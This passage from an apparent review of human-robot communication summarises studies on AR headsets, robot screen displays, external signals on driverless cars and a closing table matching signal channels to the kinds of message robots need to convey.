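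Augmented-reality headsets, which overlay computer graphics on the wearer's view, can also show a path through the air. The review describes a study by Tsamis and colleagues in which a headset showed a robot arm's planned path as a row of small spheres. People completed the task more efficiently, with fewer interruptions, and reported feeling safer. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) summarises a headset experiment in which marking the points a robot would pass through worked better than showing arrows.

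Headsets suit a trained worker who spends hours beside the same robot arm. They are less practical for a group, and a visitor without one would get no signal. Both headsets and projectors are also reliable only if the robot follows the plan they display. If it changes its route to avoid a child, an arrow showing the old route may lead someone else into its path.

### Faces that people trust and icons they understand

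Robots with screens can show a face or a symbol. In *See What I Mean?*, Ebisu, Yu and colleagues (2025) recruited 37 passers-by in a university building to guide a small robot called Cozmo through two mazes. Only the robot had information about where the walls were, and only the person could see the fire hazards. Cozmo suggested each move on its screen with eyes or icons, which were animated for some participants and static for others. Afterwards, participants explained what they thought each display meant, and the researchers scored the answers from 0 to 2.

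| Display | Completed the maze | Understood the displays (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Static eyes | 71% | 0.84 |
| Animated eyes | 68% | 0.89 |
| Static icons | 56% | 1.40 |
| Animated icons | 50% | 1.32 |

People understood the icons better but got through the maze more often with the eyes. The difference in success may be due to chance, since there were only about 18 attempts per display and no reported significance test for success. Clearer advice could also have led to more failures, because the robot couldn't detect the hazards and sometimes suggested walking into one.

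People trusted the animated displays significantly more than the static ones (7.9 compared with 6.1 on an 11-point scale), although the animated displays were no clearer. People's ratings of how well they understood the robot did not correlate significantly with their scores.

### Displays on self-driving cars

Pedestrians often rely on a driver's glance or wave when it is unclear who should go first. A driverless car can't offer either, so engineers have proposed external human–machine interfaces (eHMIs), which are lights, text and projections on the outside of the car. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), pedestrians preferred cars with eHMIs and thought visual elements such as text were the most necessary.

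A car driving past at constant speed usually needs no signal beyond its movement. Slowing down is harder to interpret, because the car might be giving way or just being cautious. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested a band of cyan light around the car that pulsed when it was about to give way. In virtual reality, 40 people each took the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver. With the light, they felt safer, trusted the cars more and reported less mental effort. The researchers found no sign that these benefits differed between the roles, and conclude that one design could serve all three.

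However, the car stopped for the participant in every situation tested. The experiment shows that people welcome a correct signal, but not how they would react to a faulty one or to a correct one meant for somebody else.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, studied that last problem by having 45 people cross a four-lane street in virtual reality while the headset tracked their eyes. Some cars displayed advice to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop") and others displayed what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving"). The displays increased people's mental load and distracted them. They also misled some people, mainly when a car gave way in a different lane from the one they had to deal with.

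"Walk" misled people more often than "Braking" in these cases, probably because it sounds like advice about the whole street, even though the car controls only its own movement. "Braking" leaves the decision to the pedestrian, but it required more attention, and people looked at the display for longer. The participants were all in their twenties and most studied or worked in transport, so children or older people might respond differently.

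Robots in a warehouse could mislead people in the same way. If one robot tells a worker to go ahead while another is coming round the corner, the worker may step into the other robot's path. The message "I am stopping" is safer because the robot can make sure it is true.

None of these visual displays helps a blind pedestrian. Colley and colleagues cite earlier research in which visually impaired people preferred clear speech. A car or robot in a public place therefore needs an audible signal too, even if text scores best with sighted people.

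### Matching the channel to the message

A robot's ordinary movement is often enough to show what it will do next. When it isn't, a designer can add the signal that takes the least effort for people nearby to follow, such as arrows on the floor for visitors or a wristband for trained staff. When a robot is unable to do something or is unsure, it usually has to use words as well, because people need to know how to respond. The table draws on the experiments above and on earlier ones with robot arms, driving scenes and spoken warnings. Cells marked "Tested" are based on experiments with people, and the others are judgements.

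| Channel | Next move | Objective | Inability | Doubt | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Tested: helps when few goals are possible | Tested: well-chosen examples may teach it | Tested: shows what a stuck arm was trying to do | Tested: people recognise hesitation | Close by, with a clear view of the robot |
| Lights | Tested: people often need to learn the code | Too little detail | Tested: red shows an error but not its cause | Would need a learned code | Large spaces with regular staff |
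| Text | Tested: clearest on video | Tested: numbers work better with examples | Tested: helps most when it includes the cause | Can name the choice the robot faces | Close by, with a shared language |
| Speech | Tested: nearly as clear as text on video | Can introduce what the robot considers | Tested: people preferred it to gestures | Tested: a warning can prepare people for mistakes | Quiet places, and people who can't see the robot |
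| Projection or headset | Tested: floor arrows were clearer than flashing lights | Could show the paths the robot rejected | Tested: people preferred speech to a projected image | Could mark both possible cups | Projection for groups indoors, headsets for trained staff |
| Wristband | Tested: shows who goes first, after training | Too little detail | Can only call for attention | Can only call for attention | Noisy workplaces with trained staff |
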